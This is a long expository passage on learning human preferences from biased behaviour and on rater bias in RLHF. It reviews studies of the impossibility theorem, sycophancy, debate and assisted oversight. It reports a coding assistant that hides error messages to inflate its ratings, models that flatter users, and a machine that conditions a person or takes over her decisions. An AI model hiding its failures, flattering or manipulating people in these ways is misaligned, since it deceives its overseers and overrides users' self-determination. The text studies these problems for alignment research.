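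Suppose every position in the chess game offers a good move and a bad one, the good move is better by 2 for someone who wants to win, and β is 1. A player who wants to win then makes the good move 88 per cent of the time, and one who wants to lose makes it 12 per cent of the time. Each good move therefore multiplies the odds that the player wants to win by about 7.4, and each blunder divides them by the same amount. After nineteen good moves and one blunder, the machine assigns a probability of almost 1 to the player having tried to win.

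The blunder does no harm because the player's other moves outweigh it. A systematic bias isn't outweighed in this way because it pushes choices in the same direction every time. The woman who plans to give up smoking lights a cigarette worth 4 to her because present bias has cut the value of abstaining from 10 to 2.5. Suppose that she smokes on 90 per cent of days and regrets it each time. Fitting the Boltzmann model with β = 1 to her behaviour will give smoking a value ln 9 ≈ 2.2 higher than abstaining. Another year of observations will reduce the uncertainty in that estimate without correcting it. Yet the same record also fits a woman with present bias and a β of about 1.5 who values abstaining far more than smoking.

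*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) also uses the example of someone who smokes every day and regrets it to show that a model can predict a person's behaviour well and still be wrong about what that person values.

Assuming the wrong bias can be as bad as assuming none. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student has underestimated the work, as people commonly do. A machine that attributed the delay to present bias might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so that the student could do more of it.

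### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a machine can't learn people's biases and preferences together without further assumptions, however much behaviour it sees.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair made up of a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour, errors included. Her behaviour is a policy π, and a pair fits it if p(R) = π. They assume the machine has the best evidence it could have, which is complete knowledge of what she would do in every situation. Even so, every possible reward function fits, because any R can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always produces π. Whatever the machine then does, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some reward function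 that fits her behaviour.

Three of the pairs that fit are so crude that Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate:

- **She wants nothing.** The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner produces her behaviour regardless.
- **She wants exactly what she does.** The reward is 1 for whatever she does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
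- **She wants the opposite of what she does.** The reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of something. A program can reproduce the person's behaviour from any pair that fits by applying the planner to the reward function, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. Each degenerate pair only adds a few lines of code to a description of the behaviour, so it is about as simple as a pair that fits can be.

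A sensible account of the person is probably longer, because it has to include facts that her behaviour doesn't. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to separate how much of each price came from the irrelevant number and how much from the person's liking for chocolate or wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible account is longer but don't prove it. Even the part they prove assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible account was very short.

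They also have a result that doesn't need the conjecture. In any sensible account of a person, we can reverse the sign of the reward function and make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives. The two changes cancel, so the behaviour is the same, but in the new account the person wants the opposite. The new account is barely longer than the old one, so a preference for simplicity doesn't give us a way to choose between them.

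A small example shows how complete the tie is. Suppose someone picks A over B 80 per cent of the time. With two options, the Boltzmann formula becomes

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(U_A − U_B))),

where U_A and U_B are the values of the options to the person. If β = 1 and A is better by 1.39, P(A) is 0.8. If β = −1, so that the person tends to pick the worse option, and B is better by 1.39, the two minus signs cancel and P(A) is again 0.8. A million more choices wouldn't help, because both accounts give every choice the same probability. A machine that began by giving the perverse account a probability of 1 per cent would still give it 1 per cent at the end.

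The pair β = 2 and a difference of 0.69 also fits, but that ambiguity is harmless because A still comes out ahead. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem also differs from the one Ng and Russell found in 2000, that many reward functions fit the same optimal policy. Observing someone in varied environments can reduce Ng and Russell's problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which connects this research with economists' models of choice over time, cites a proof that sufficiently different environments yield a reward function that transfers to new ones. More environments don't help with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because their machine already has a complete description of what the person would do in all of them.

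### Normative assumptions

Most people would immediately reject β = −1 because they assume that people tend to choose what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. Normative assumptions are about what people want or what counts as good reasoning, and observing behaviour cannot establish them. Another example is the assumption that regret usually indicates a mistake.

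A machine that asks a person what she wants still has to make assumptions about how her behaviour relates to her wishes, because her answer is also behaviour. Someone who always acted against her own wishes would misreport them too. To learn from people's answers, the machine has to assume that they mostly say what they mean.

Knowing how someone reaches a decision can help show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a woman playing poker with a strong hand against a man who has been betting confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his manner that his hand must be better. Her action is the same in both cases, but her reasoning is different. A machine that could read the steps in her reasoning could tell which she wanted, but only if it knew what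 each step meant, which is hard to work out for a human brain.

People judge one another's motives all the time and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions. But in one study they cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

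The theorem is therefore less damaging than it looks, but it still matters a great deal. Hardly anyone would object to building in the assumption that people usually pursue what they want, and that assumption is enough to rule out the perverse explanations. It doesn't settle ordinary cases. In an interview for *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (Davey, 2018), Owain Evans imagines someone who has promised to clean the house but can't resist a last-minute invitation to a party. He asks, "Is this a bias, or your value of living for the moment?" Any machine that learns from the person's choice needs an answer, or at least a probability for each answer. Russell wants designers to put in no values of their own, but they have to build in some view of which choices are mistakes, and therefore of what the person truly prefers.

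### Writing biases in and learning them from data

Researchers have long known that the standard models of behaviour are wrong in most applications. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes between improving these models by adding detail by hand and learning better ones from data.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman built a more detailed model by hand. Their program takes as input an agent's route through a small town with two donut shops, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop. It then computes how probable each of many possible agents is, given that route. These agents differ in how much they like each place, what they believe about opening hours, how randomly they choose and how strong their present bias is. Some are naive and don't foresee that they will give in to temptation, while others are sophisticated and plan around it.

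A naive agent who prefers the café may take the shortest route, pass a donut shop and go in, while a sophisticated one takes a longer route to avoid the shop. In one test, the agent ate donuts on two of three trips and took the long way to the café on the other. The program estimated a 0.59 probability that the agent preferred the café. A version without present bias concluded that the agent preferred donuts, and could explain the café trip only as a random error.

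Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54 per cent also thought the agent preferred the café. With a margin of error of 7 points, that is compatible with an even split. Another experiment gives better support. Its 120 participants knew that the agent was familiar with the town and had seen it choose the café before, and they rated temptation as the most plausible explanation of both the lapse and the detour. But agreement with human judges shows only that the program's assumptions match theirs, because there was no real diner whose preferences the researchers could check.

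The program can also consider only the biases its designers specified. Shah and colleagues tried to avoid this by having a neural network learn the planner. They simulated twelve kinds of agent moving around 14 × 14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, present-biased, overconfident or underconfident. Half of the twelve kinds also made random errors. The network saw how an agent behaved in 8,000 grids.

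The impossibility theorem rules out learning with no assumptions, so Shah and colleagues assumed that an agent plans the same way in every grid and tested two methods, each with one further modest assumption. The first was given the true rewards in 7,000 grids, learned the agent's planner from those, and used it to infer the rewards in the other 1,000. The second was given none of the rewards but assumed that the agent was close to optimal, so it started with a network trained to plan well and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. The researchers scored each method by how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards.

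| What the method assumed about the agent | Share of available reward |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 67% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 80% |
| Planner learned from grids with known rewards | 90% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, starting near optimal | 86% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, with no such start | 3% |

The last row illustrates the theorem. From the behaviour of a perfect agent, this version inferred rewards that were almost useless, yet it predicted 72 per cent of the agent's moves in new grids, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started near optimal.

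Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the network planned inaccurately. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planning calculation, the score for perfect agents rose from about 87 to 98 per cent. They concluded that the accuracy lost by using the network far outweighed the benefit of learning biases. That seems too pessimistic on their own figures, because the exact calculation scored only 9 per cent with agents that were perfect apart from random errors, and averaged 72 per cent over all twelve kinds of agent. Better networks might also reduce the loss. A more lasting limitation is that people, unlike the simulated agents, probably have different biases in different tasks.

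### Mistakes can be informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a person who makes mistakes is often easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one. A perfectly rational person picks A over B every time, whether A is slightly better or vastly better. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 picks A 55 per cent of the time if it is better by 0.2 and 99 per cent if it is better by 4.6, so how often they err shows how strongly they prefer A.

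Chan and colleagues simulated eight departures from perfect rationality, including random error, optimism, several forms of short-sightedness and the illusion of control, in which people underestimate the role of chance. They placed simulated people in twenty small random environments and gave the machine the correct model of each person. For seven of the eight, the machine learned more than it could from a perfectly rational person at one or more strengths of the bias. The exception was a model of how people perceive gains and losses.

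The same thing happened in a driving simulation. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whether or not she cared much about speed, so watching her removed less than 1 per cent of the machine's uncertainty about her preferences. A driver who planned only three steps ahead merged if she cared little about speed but drove off the road to overtake if she cared a lot, so watching her removed about half of the uncertainty.

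All this depends on the machine having the right model. When Chan and colleagues had it treat systematically biased people as Boltzmann-rational, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. But an approximate model was often good enough. A machine that knew the kind of bias but misjudged its strength usually did better than one that assumed random errors, and so did one that confused two forms of short-sightedness.

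These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to build psychology into machines, but the people were all simulated, and each had one bias that the researchers had chosen. Real people have many biases at once, some of which psychologists may not have discovered. Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot, but this would be useful only if the robot knew they were doing so.

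### How wrong can the model be?

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred preferences. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) showed that, in the worst case, the second error can be large. For any set of observed actions drawn from a continuous range, such as steering angles, they could construct a person whose behaviour was as close as they liked to the machine's model, but whose preferences the machine would get badly wrong. The construction is contrived, because the person has to deviate from the model at exactly the actions the machine observes.

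Their other answer rules out such cases by assuming that behaviour responds smoothly to preferences. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes that person choose vanilla. They then prove that

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the human model.

The error in the human model is a standard measure of how far the predicted action probabilities are from the true ones, and c measures how sharply the reward affects behaviour. Halving the error in the model halves the limit on the error in the reward. For short-sightedness, the limit shrinks in proportion to the error in the discount factor. Hong and colleagues admit that the smoothness assumption fails even in some simple navigation problems.

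They tested the idea with recordings of ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The machine had to infer the pad's position. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had flown far enough sideways, so a machine that assumed they were experts would infer the wrong position. As the researchers blended more of the players' real behaviour into the machine's model, its estimate steadily improved. This is one of the few tests to use data from real people, but the preference was a single number, and a network that imitated all ten players together stood in for the person.

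Skalse and Abate (2024) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They object that Hong and colleagues' measure of the distance between reward functions is misleading, because it counts a reward function and its exact opposite as close together if all their values are small, even though pursuing one instead of the other would be disastrous. Their own measure runs from 0 to 1 and is zero only if two reward functions rank all policies identically.

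By this measure, a wrong value of β does no harm, because it changes the scale of the inferred reward but not the ranking. However, if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, the distance between the two reward functions is no longer guaranteed to be below 0.5, the point at which they are almost unrelated. The same is true of errors about how actions change the world.

Some parts of a reward function cancel out at one discount factor but not at another. Suppose a reward function gives 940 points for entering a room and takes away 1,000 at the next step. For someone with a discount factor of 0.94, the later loss is worth 0.94 × 1,000 = 940 now, so the two cancel and never affect her behaviour. A machine that assumes a factor of 0.94 therefore can't infer from her behaviour whether her reward function includes them. If her factor is actually 0.95, the loss is worth 950, and each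 visit leaves her 10 points worse off. The bonus and penalty can be as large as we like, so the effect of a tiny error in the discount factor can outweigh the rest of the reward function.

Such a reward function is as contrived as Hong and colleagues' worst case, and few people have preferences like it. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out strange reward functions might restore some guarantees, though designers would then have to be sure they hadn't ruled out the true one. The results are compatible. Better models of people have led to better estimates of what they want in natural examples, but behaviour alone can't guarantee this in general. Sensitivity to the assumed discount factor is also a problem, because published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely and present bias doesn't fit a constant factor at all.

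### People who are still learning

Most of this research treats a person's biases as fixed. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell (2026), study someone who makes mistakes because she is still finding out what she likes. An example is a new subscriber to a film service who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. The machine observes what she watches but not how much she enjoys it.

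Abdel Sadek and colleagues first assume only that, as she learns, her average loss per choice compared with always making the best choice shrinks towards zero. The machine can then find her favourite by guessing that the best option is whatever she chose last. If her total loss over T choices is at most f(T), the machine's total loss from following its guesses is at most 1 + f(T). But they prove that no method is guaranteed to learn how much she likes everything else. Once she watches only thrillers, her choices don't show whether she finds comedies almost as good or can't stand them. The machine needs this information when there are no thrillers left.

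The result is better if she is Boltzmann-rational and her estimates of what she likes become accurate over time. She then keeps watching the occasional comedy, and the machine can infer how much she likes each genre from how often she watches it. As in Chan, Critch and Dragan's simulations, her continuing errors make this possible. However, the machine must have the correct value of her β, and β must stay constant. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) instead adjusts β for each piece of feedback, to try to correct for bias in people's ratings of chatbot answers.

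Neither assumption made by Abdel Sadek and colleagues covers the smoker. She has years of experience and already knows she would rather abstain, yet she smokes on nine days out of ten. If we applied the rule that identifies the film-watcher's favourite, we would wrongly conclude that she prefers smoking to abstaining.

### Using biases against people

The knowledge needed to correct for a bias can also be used to exploit it. A machine with a model of the smoker's present bias could help her by keeping cigarettes out of reach, but a cigarette company could use the same model to offer her one when she is most likely to accept.

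This danger can arise even without a malicious designer. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, then infers from their purchases that they really like the products. They define overriding someone's preferences as putting that person in a situation where her behaviour serves those preferences badly. Their examples range from advertising and propaganda to drugs and brain surgery.

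They also show how a machine that is trying to help could end up doing this. Suppose that, left alone, a woman's life has a value of 5 by her real preferences. The machine could instead condition her to pursue something very easy to supply. By her real preferences, that life would have a value of 4.5. But the machine gives a probability of 0.01 to the idea that the conditioned wants would count as her true preferences, in which case the value would be 100. The expected value of conditioning her is then

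0.99 × 4.5 + 0.01 × 100 ≈ 5.5,

so the machine goes ahead, even though it is 99 per cent sure that this is bad for her.

If she is imperfectly rational, the machine can raise the expected value even without the unlikely possibility, by taking over her decisions and making them better than she would. Milli and colleagues had argued that a machine which serves people well shouldn't always obey them when they are irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann call their own conclusion the darker side of that argument, because such a machine "would take control away from an irrational human". They add that their mathematics doesn't yet represent mental integrity or self-determination. A designer who wanted people to remain free to make their own mistakes would have to add that freedom as a further normative assumption.

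## Biased judgement in the training of language models

Like the machine that watched the smoker, language models trained with RLHF learn from human behaviour, in this case a person's choice between two answers. That person may be tired, in a hurry or unable to tell which answer is right. Developers train a model on many of these choices, so a mistake that raters share can regularly affect its answers.

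### How RLHF works

RLHF starts from a model that has learned to predict text and, usually, to imitate example answers that people wrote or selected. Training then goes as follows:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt.
2. A rater reads them and picks the best one, following the developer's instructions.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that accounts for the raters' choices.
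4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to raise its scores.

The reward model uses the Boltzmann formula for two options, but replaces each answer's value to the rater with the answer's score. Developers normally use the same rationality parameter β for all raters and questions. Some methods skip the reward model and train directly on the raters' choices, but they make the same assumption about raters.

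People also choose the example answers, write the raters' instructions, design the rating screen and test the finished model, so their judgement affects every stage. The online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the winning answer is only better than the alternatives on the screen, and all of them may be wrong. According to *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies the book, developers use preferences when a question has no right answer, such as which of two poems is better. They can reward correctness directly if a program can check a maths answer or test some code, so they depend on raters most for tasks where the raters' mistakes are hardest to catch.

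Reinforcement learning can greatly enlarge a small bias. Suppose raters compare an accurate answer with one that flatters the user, and pick the flattering one 60 per cent of the time. With β = 1, the reward model fits these choices by scoring the flattering answer ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher. A model that copied the raters would flatter 60 per cent of the time. But RLHF trains the model to maximise its score minus a penalty, with weight λ, for moving away from the starting model. If the starting model was equally likely to give either answer, the best policy gives the flattering one with odds of exp(0.41/λ) to 1. When λ is 0.04, a value from one of the experiments described below, the odds are about 25,000 to 1. Real training may stop well short of this, but it shifts the model in the same direction.

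### What raters reward

Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, is the best-known bias of this kind. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues studied it in 2023, and a short research note, *RLHF Drives Sycophancy via Preference Judgments* (2026), quotes their main findings. Answers that matched the user's views were more likely to be preferred in comparisons. Both people and reward models sometimes rated convincing flattery above a correct answer, so the reward models had evidently learned the raters' weaknesses along with their standards.

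Raters are probably not the only cause of flattery. In earlier tests by Ethan Perez and colleagues, larger models flattered users more, but flattery showed no clear trend as RLHF continued. A model that has learned to predict text might agree with a user because opinions in its training data are often followed by similar ones. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Ask Don't Tell* that the way people phrase their input also affects how much a model flatters them.

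Flattery can harm the people who enjoy it. If a man describes a quarrel with a friend, the model might assure him that he was right when he was mostly to blame. He may rate the answer highly and then put off an apology that would have saved the friendship. Collecting ratings from users instead of paid raters wouldn't solve this problem. Users' ratings express sincere preferences, but these may differ from what they would want if they could see the effect on their friendships.

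Length and confidence are easier to notice than accuracy. A rater comparing two answers to a history question may prefer the longer one because it looks more thorough, or the one that gives a date without hedging, even if the date is wrong. If enough raters do this, the reward model will learn to give higher scores for length and confidence regardless of accuracy. These biases are hard to remove because longer answers are sometimes more thorough and confidence is sometimes justified. A flat penalty on length would also discourage useful detail.

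Fluency also biases raters, as their preference for convincing flattery suggests. A rater who can't check a claim may judge the quality of the writing instead.

Psychologists know of other distortions that could affect ratings. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, mention context effects, in which an irrelevant extra option changes people's choice between the others, and satisficing, in which people stop looking once something seems good enough. A rater who satisfices might read the first answer, find it acceptable and skim the second. Voudouris and colleagues note that researchers have rarely applied this work to open-ended text. Little is also known about how the rating screen affects judgement. According to the RLHF textbook, for example, users can think a reasoning model less intelligent if it replies too fast.

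### Answers that raters can't check

Raters make some errors because they cannot detect the flaws in a model's work. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) studied people who lacked the time or expertise to judge a model's answers or programs, and found that models could mislead them into thinking the work was better than it was. Training can unintentionally encourage this, because an answer with a flaw the rater misses earns the same score as a flawless one and may be easier to produce.

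Leon Lang and colleagues (2024), including Russell, analysed the problem mathematically for raters who see only part of what a system does. One failure they describe is deceptive inflation, in which the system makes its performance look better than it is. Suppose a coding assistant's programs work six times out of ten, and the rater reads only its reports, giving 1 for a reported success and 0 for a reported failure. If the assistant reports every failure, its average rating is 0.6. If it hides the error messages, every report looks clean and its average rises to 1, so training will favour hiding them.

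A rater who knew that the assistant hid its errors would take a clean report to mean a 60 per cent chance of success and score it 0.6, so the assistant would gain nothing by hiding them. Lang and colleagues therefore discuss modelling raters' beliefs and using the model to correct their feedback. This would help only if the developer knew what the raters believed, which takes further assumptions of the kind that the impossibility theorem shows are needed.

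### What raters believe a model can do

A rater may see everything a system does and still be wrong about what it will do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff edge or a longer, safer road to its destination. A rater watches both drives and must say which is better. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but the car will only imitate what it learns, and imperfect imitation there could be fatal.

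In a simple version of their example, let the long, safe road be worth 0, and let the cliff road be worth +1 if the car gets through and −1 if it doesn't. A rater who assumes perfect driving values the cliff road at 1 and prefers it. If the trained car would fail six times in ten, the cliff road is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the rater has taught the car to take a bad risk. A rater who underestimates the car teaches it to take the safe road even when the cliff road is better.

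Dandekar and colleagues put this into the usual model of choice by replacing the reward of each action with its advantage, meaning how much better the action is than what the system would do on average. They calculate the advantage by assuming that the system will go on to behave as the rater expects, so that

P(A) = logistic(α(Adv(A) − Adv(B))),

where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) and α plays the role of β. They then ask what a rater ought to believe. In general, the answer isn't that the system will be perfect, but that it will be as good as training on the available comparisons can make it. They prove a limit on how much performance a false belief can cost, and in their simulations systems usually did best when the beliefs were closest to this ideal.

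They also ran a study with human raters, in which simple prompts about a system's abilities changed both the raters' beliefs and their preferences. This is encouraging, because a false belief is easier to correct than a cognitive bias. Developers could tell raters how often the system fails at each kind of task. The same issue arises with language models, where a rater may prefer an answer that states a drug dose from memory to one that refers the user to the leaflet. Whether that preference is sensible depends on how often the model gets doses right. However, nobody knows exactly how capable a model will be until its training is over, so raters can only approximate the ideal belief.

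### Giving suspect choices less weight

If developers knew which choices a bias had distorted, they could train less on those choices. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Tiffany Horter and colleagues try to do this by giving each comparison its own β.

They illustrate the idea with a puzzle by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Linda is an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares deeply about discrimination. Is she more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement? Most people pick the feminist bank teller, but that can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

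For each comparison, another language model acts as a judge and estimates D, the probability that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The comparison then gets

β = logistic(k(θ − D)).

Here θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a β of logistic(3) ≈ 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets logistic(−3) ≈ 0.05. Horter and colleagues used much steeper curves. In their larger experiment k was 30 and θ was 0.4, so β dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 as D rose from 0.3 to 0.5.

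This can overcome a biased majority. Suppose three raters pick the feminist bank teller, each with D = 0.8, and one picks the bank teller, with D = 0.2. At the start of training, when the two answers have equal scores, each choice pulls on the scores in proportion to its β. The three biased choices have a combined pull of 3 × 0.05 = 0.15, compared with 0.95 for the correct one. Lowering β equally for everyone wouldn't help, because the biased choices would still outweigh the correct one by three to one.

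The judge assesses both the question and the rater's choice. If a rater with statistical training gets the Linda problem right, that answer should keep its full weight, because a correct answer to a tempting question is especially informative. When Horter and colleagues lowered β for tempting questions regardless of the rater's choice, the method did no better than ordinary RLHF.

#### The experiments

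Horter and colleagues used two collections of multiple-choice questions designed to provoke biases. BRU has 205 questions covering eight biases, including the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy. CogBias has about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. The researchers reduced each question to two answers, one sound and one typical of the bias, and labelled the biased answer as the rater's choice three times out of four. After training, they measured how often the model gave the sound answer to new questions.

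| Model | CogBias | BRU |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 42.4% | about 41% |
| After RLHF with β = 1 | about 1.8% | about 10% |
| After RLHF with β adjusted for each choice | 67.6% | 49.2% |

Ordinary RLHF amplified the bias in its training labels. A quarter of the labels favoured the sound answer, but on CogBias the trained model gave that answer less than 2 per cent of the time. The adjusted version did better than the original model even though most of its labels were wrong. With five biased labels for every sound one, it still gave the sound answer 53.5 per cent of the time. Its score on a separate test of truthfulness barely changed. BRU had only 21 test questions, so the improvement over the original model there could be due to chance.

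No human raters took part in this training; the researchers simulated the biased labels. Every question also had an answer they could treat as sound, and developers who have such answers can reward them directly. The method would be most valuable for open-ended questions, which have no answer key and where biases may be subtler than in a textbook puzzle.

The judge may also share the biases it is meant to detect. Language models pick up human biases from their training text and can acquire more in later training. The CogBias judge, a small model, correctly identified the more biased of two answers 82 per cent of the time. For the 21 biases it recognised with more than 85 per cent accuracy, adjusting β raised the share of sound answers by over 80 percentage points compared with ordinary RLHF. For the four it recognised less than 55 per cent of the time, the gain was at most 1 percentage point.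 The researchers had also checked the judge against 20 labelled examples of each bias and reversed its scores where it consistently chose the wrong answer, so the method still relied on someone to decide which answers were mistakes.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's choices risks paternalism. They say they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological research has found people to be less rational. This defence is reasonable for the Linda problem, but it helps less when a user prefers a warm, reassuring answer to a blunt one, since that could reflect a weakness for flattery or a legitimate preference about tone.

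### Five bottlenecks in human supervision

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment is a human problem*, argue that human judgement is critical at every stage of training and that researchers know strikingly little about it. They identify five bottlenecks, and the cases above illustrate most of them:

- **Biased and context-sensitive judgement.** Raters like flattery, and their choices depend on how developers present the options.
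- **Plural and contested values.** Raters may disagree because they want different things, not because some of them are mistaken.
- **Limited attention and throughput.** Models produce far more text than people can read carefully.
- **Limited counterfactual reasoning.** People find it hard to work out what would have happened otherwise, as when a rater has to imagine a weaker driver on the cliff road.
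- **Expertise-limited verification.** People can't always tell whether an answer in an unfamiliar field is right.

Voudouris and colleagues want to use the cognitive and social sciences to amplify human supervision, so that it stays reliable as models produce more output and exceed people's unaided expertise. AISI, where several of them work, lists more specific ideas as open questions in a research agenda, *Cognitive Science*. For example, would it help to pool several raters' answers, give more weight to confident ones, let raters discuss their choices or allow them more time?

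Pooling raters' judgements reduces random errors but can make a shared bias worse. If each of 15 raters independently has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 79 per cent of the time. If a shared bias cuts each rater's chance to 40 per cent, the majority will be right only about 21 per cent of the time. Pooling also hides disagreements about values, because the model is trained on the majority's preferences.

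Giving raters more time would ease the attention problem but reduce the number of ratings they produce. AISI also worries that people who audit AI systems for rare, dangerous actions will find it difficult to stay alert, because nearly everything they see is harmless.

#### Dividing the work

Another approach is to split a task that is too hard to judge into parts that people can judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that most current methods of this kind assume one person can judge each part clearly and correctly. But experts will disagree about some parts, such as how much a particular experiment reveals about whether a model is scheming. Splitting the task is still worthwhile if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody yet knows how often this is true of alignment research.

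Shared errors can also make people far too confident in a safety assessment if they assume the errors are independent. Suppose an assessment fails only if two judgements are both wrong, and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the assessment fails 1 per cent of the time. If both judgements depend on the same mistaken assumption, it could fail up to 10 per cent of the time.

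AISI's agenda also includes debate, in which one copy of a model tries to expose the flaws in another's argument while a person judges. In earlier experiments with human debaters, those arguing dishonestly could win by using ambiguous language or making arguments whose flaws were hard to find.

#### Help from another model

Developers can also give raters an AI assistant. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested this on 3,957 questions about topics such as deception, unsafe plans and factual accuracy. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people and usually combined three people's answers by vote. Without help, these panels were right 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 65.3 per cent for a Claude Sonnet model. But the panels and the model often made different mistakes. The panels were right and the model wrong on 12.7 per cent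 of the questions, so a perfect method of choosing between them would be right 65.3 + 12.7 = 78 per cent of the time.

In one kind of assistance, raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order, with a short reason for each. In another, Google's Gemini divided the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. With help, raters corrected far fewer of the models' mistakes but did better on the questions the models got right, so overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7 per cent with the list of answers and 64.5 per cent with the smaller questions. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, the panels' accuracy fell from 36.7 per cent without help to 20.6 per cent with the list of answers. On those that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2 per cent to 21.8 per cent with the smaller questions.

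This loss matters because the main reason to have people check the model is to catch its mistakes. The panels were also less accurate with assistance on one set of detailed, unsafe plans. They were right 89.7 per cent of the time without help, but 81.2 and 84.9 per cent of the time with the two kinds of assistance. The comparison doesn't prove that the assistance caused the difference, because Shi and colleagues collected the ratings in separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random.

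They also tried rules for choosing automatically between the human and AI answers, based mostly on each side's confidence. Even with the rule that did best on the test questions in each case, the result averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources. Confidence was only a modest guide to which answer was right, which is discouraging for AISI's idea of giving confident raters more weight. Shi and colleagues suggest asking raters for their own view before showing them any advice, or giving them evidence without the model's verdict.

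### Biases of developers and policymakers

The people who design or regulate this training have biases too, and Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, review how these might affect their decisions. Before launching a product, a team may deal with the harms that come to mind most easily and set no goals for the rest. Policymakers may concentrate on harms that have already happened because hindsight makes them look predictable. Forecasters may show anchoring, staying too close to the first date that a respected researcher mentions. Knowing about anchoring doesn't remove it, but in one experiment people were less affected after listing reasons why the first figure was irrelevant. Written records of what people predicted, and why, reduce hindsight bias. Consulting others can also help. In a repeat of the Linda experiment, 58 per cent of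 people answered incorrectly, but small incentives reduced this to 33 per cent, and letting participants also consult two others reduced it to 17 per cent. Most of this evidence comes from laboratory tasks unrelated to AI, and Roy-Stang and Davies propose experiments to test whether the same biases and remedies matter in decisions about AI.

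## What explanations are for in value alignment

Raters, developers and policymakers judge AI systems with limited attention and their own biases, so a common proposal is that the systems should explain themselves. But "explanation" can mean several things, which help with different problems.

### Kinds of explanation

Suppose Clara's travel assistant proposes an earlier flight and she asks why. It might answer that the earlier flight has a safer connection. Researchers call this kind of explanation to a user local because it covers a single decision. A global explanation would describe how the assistant chooses flights in general, such as by giving safe connections more weight than price. Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, find requirements of both kinds in checklists for governments that buy AI systems.

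With interpretability, engineers would examine the activity of the assistant's neural network while it compares flights. Clara couldn't do much with the raw numbers, but the engineers might find a cause that the assistant never mentions.

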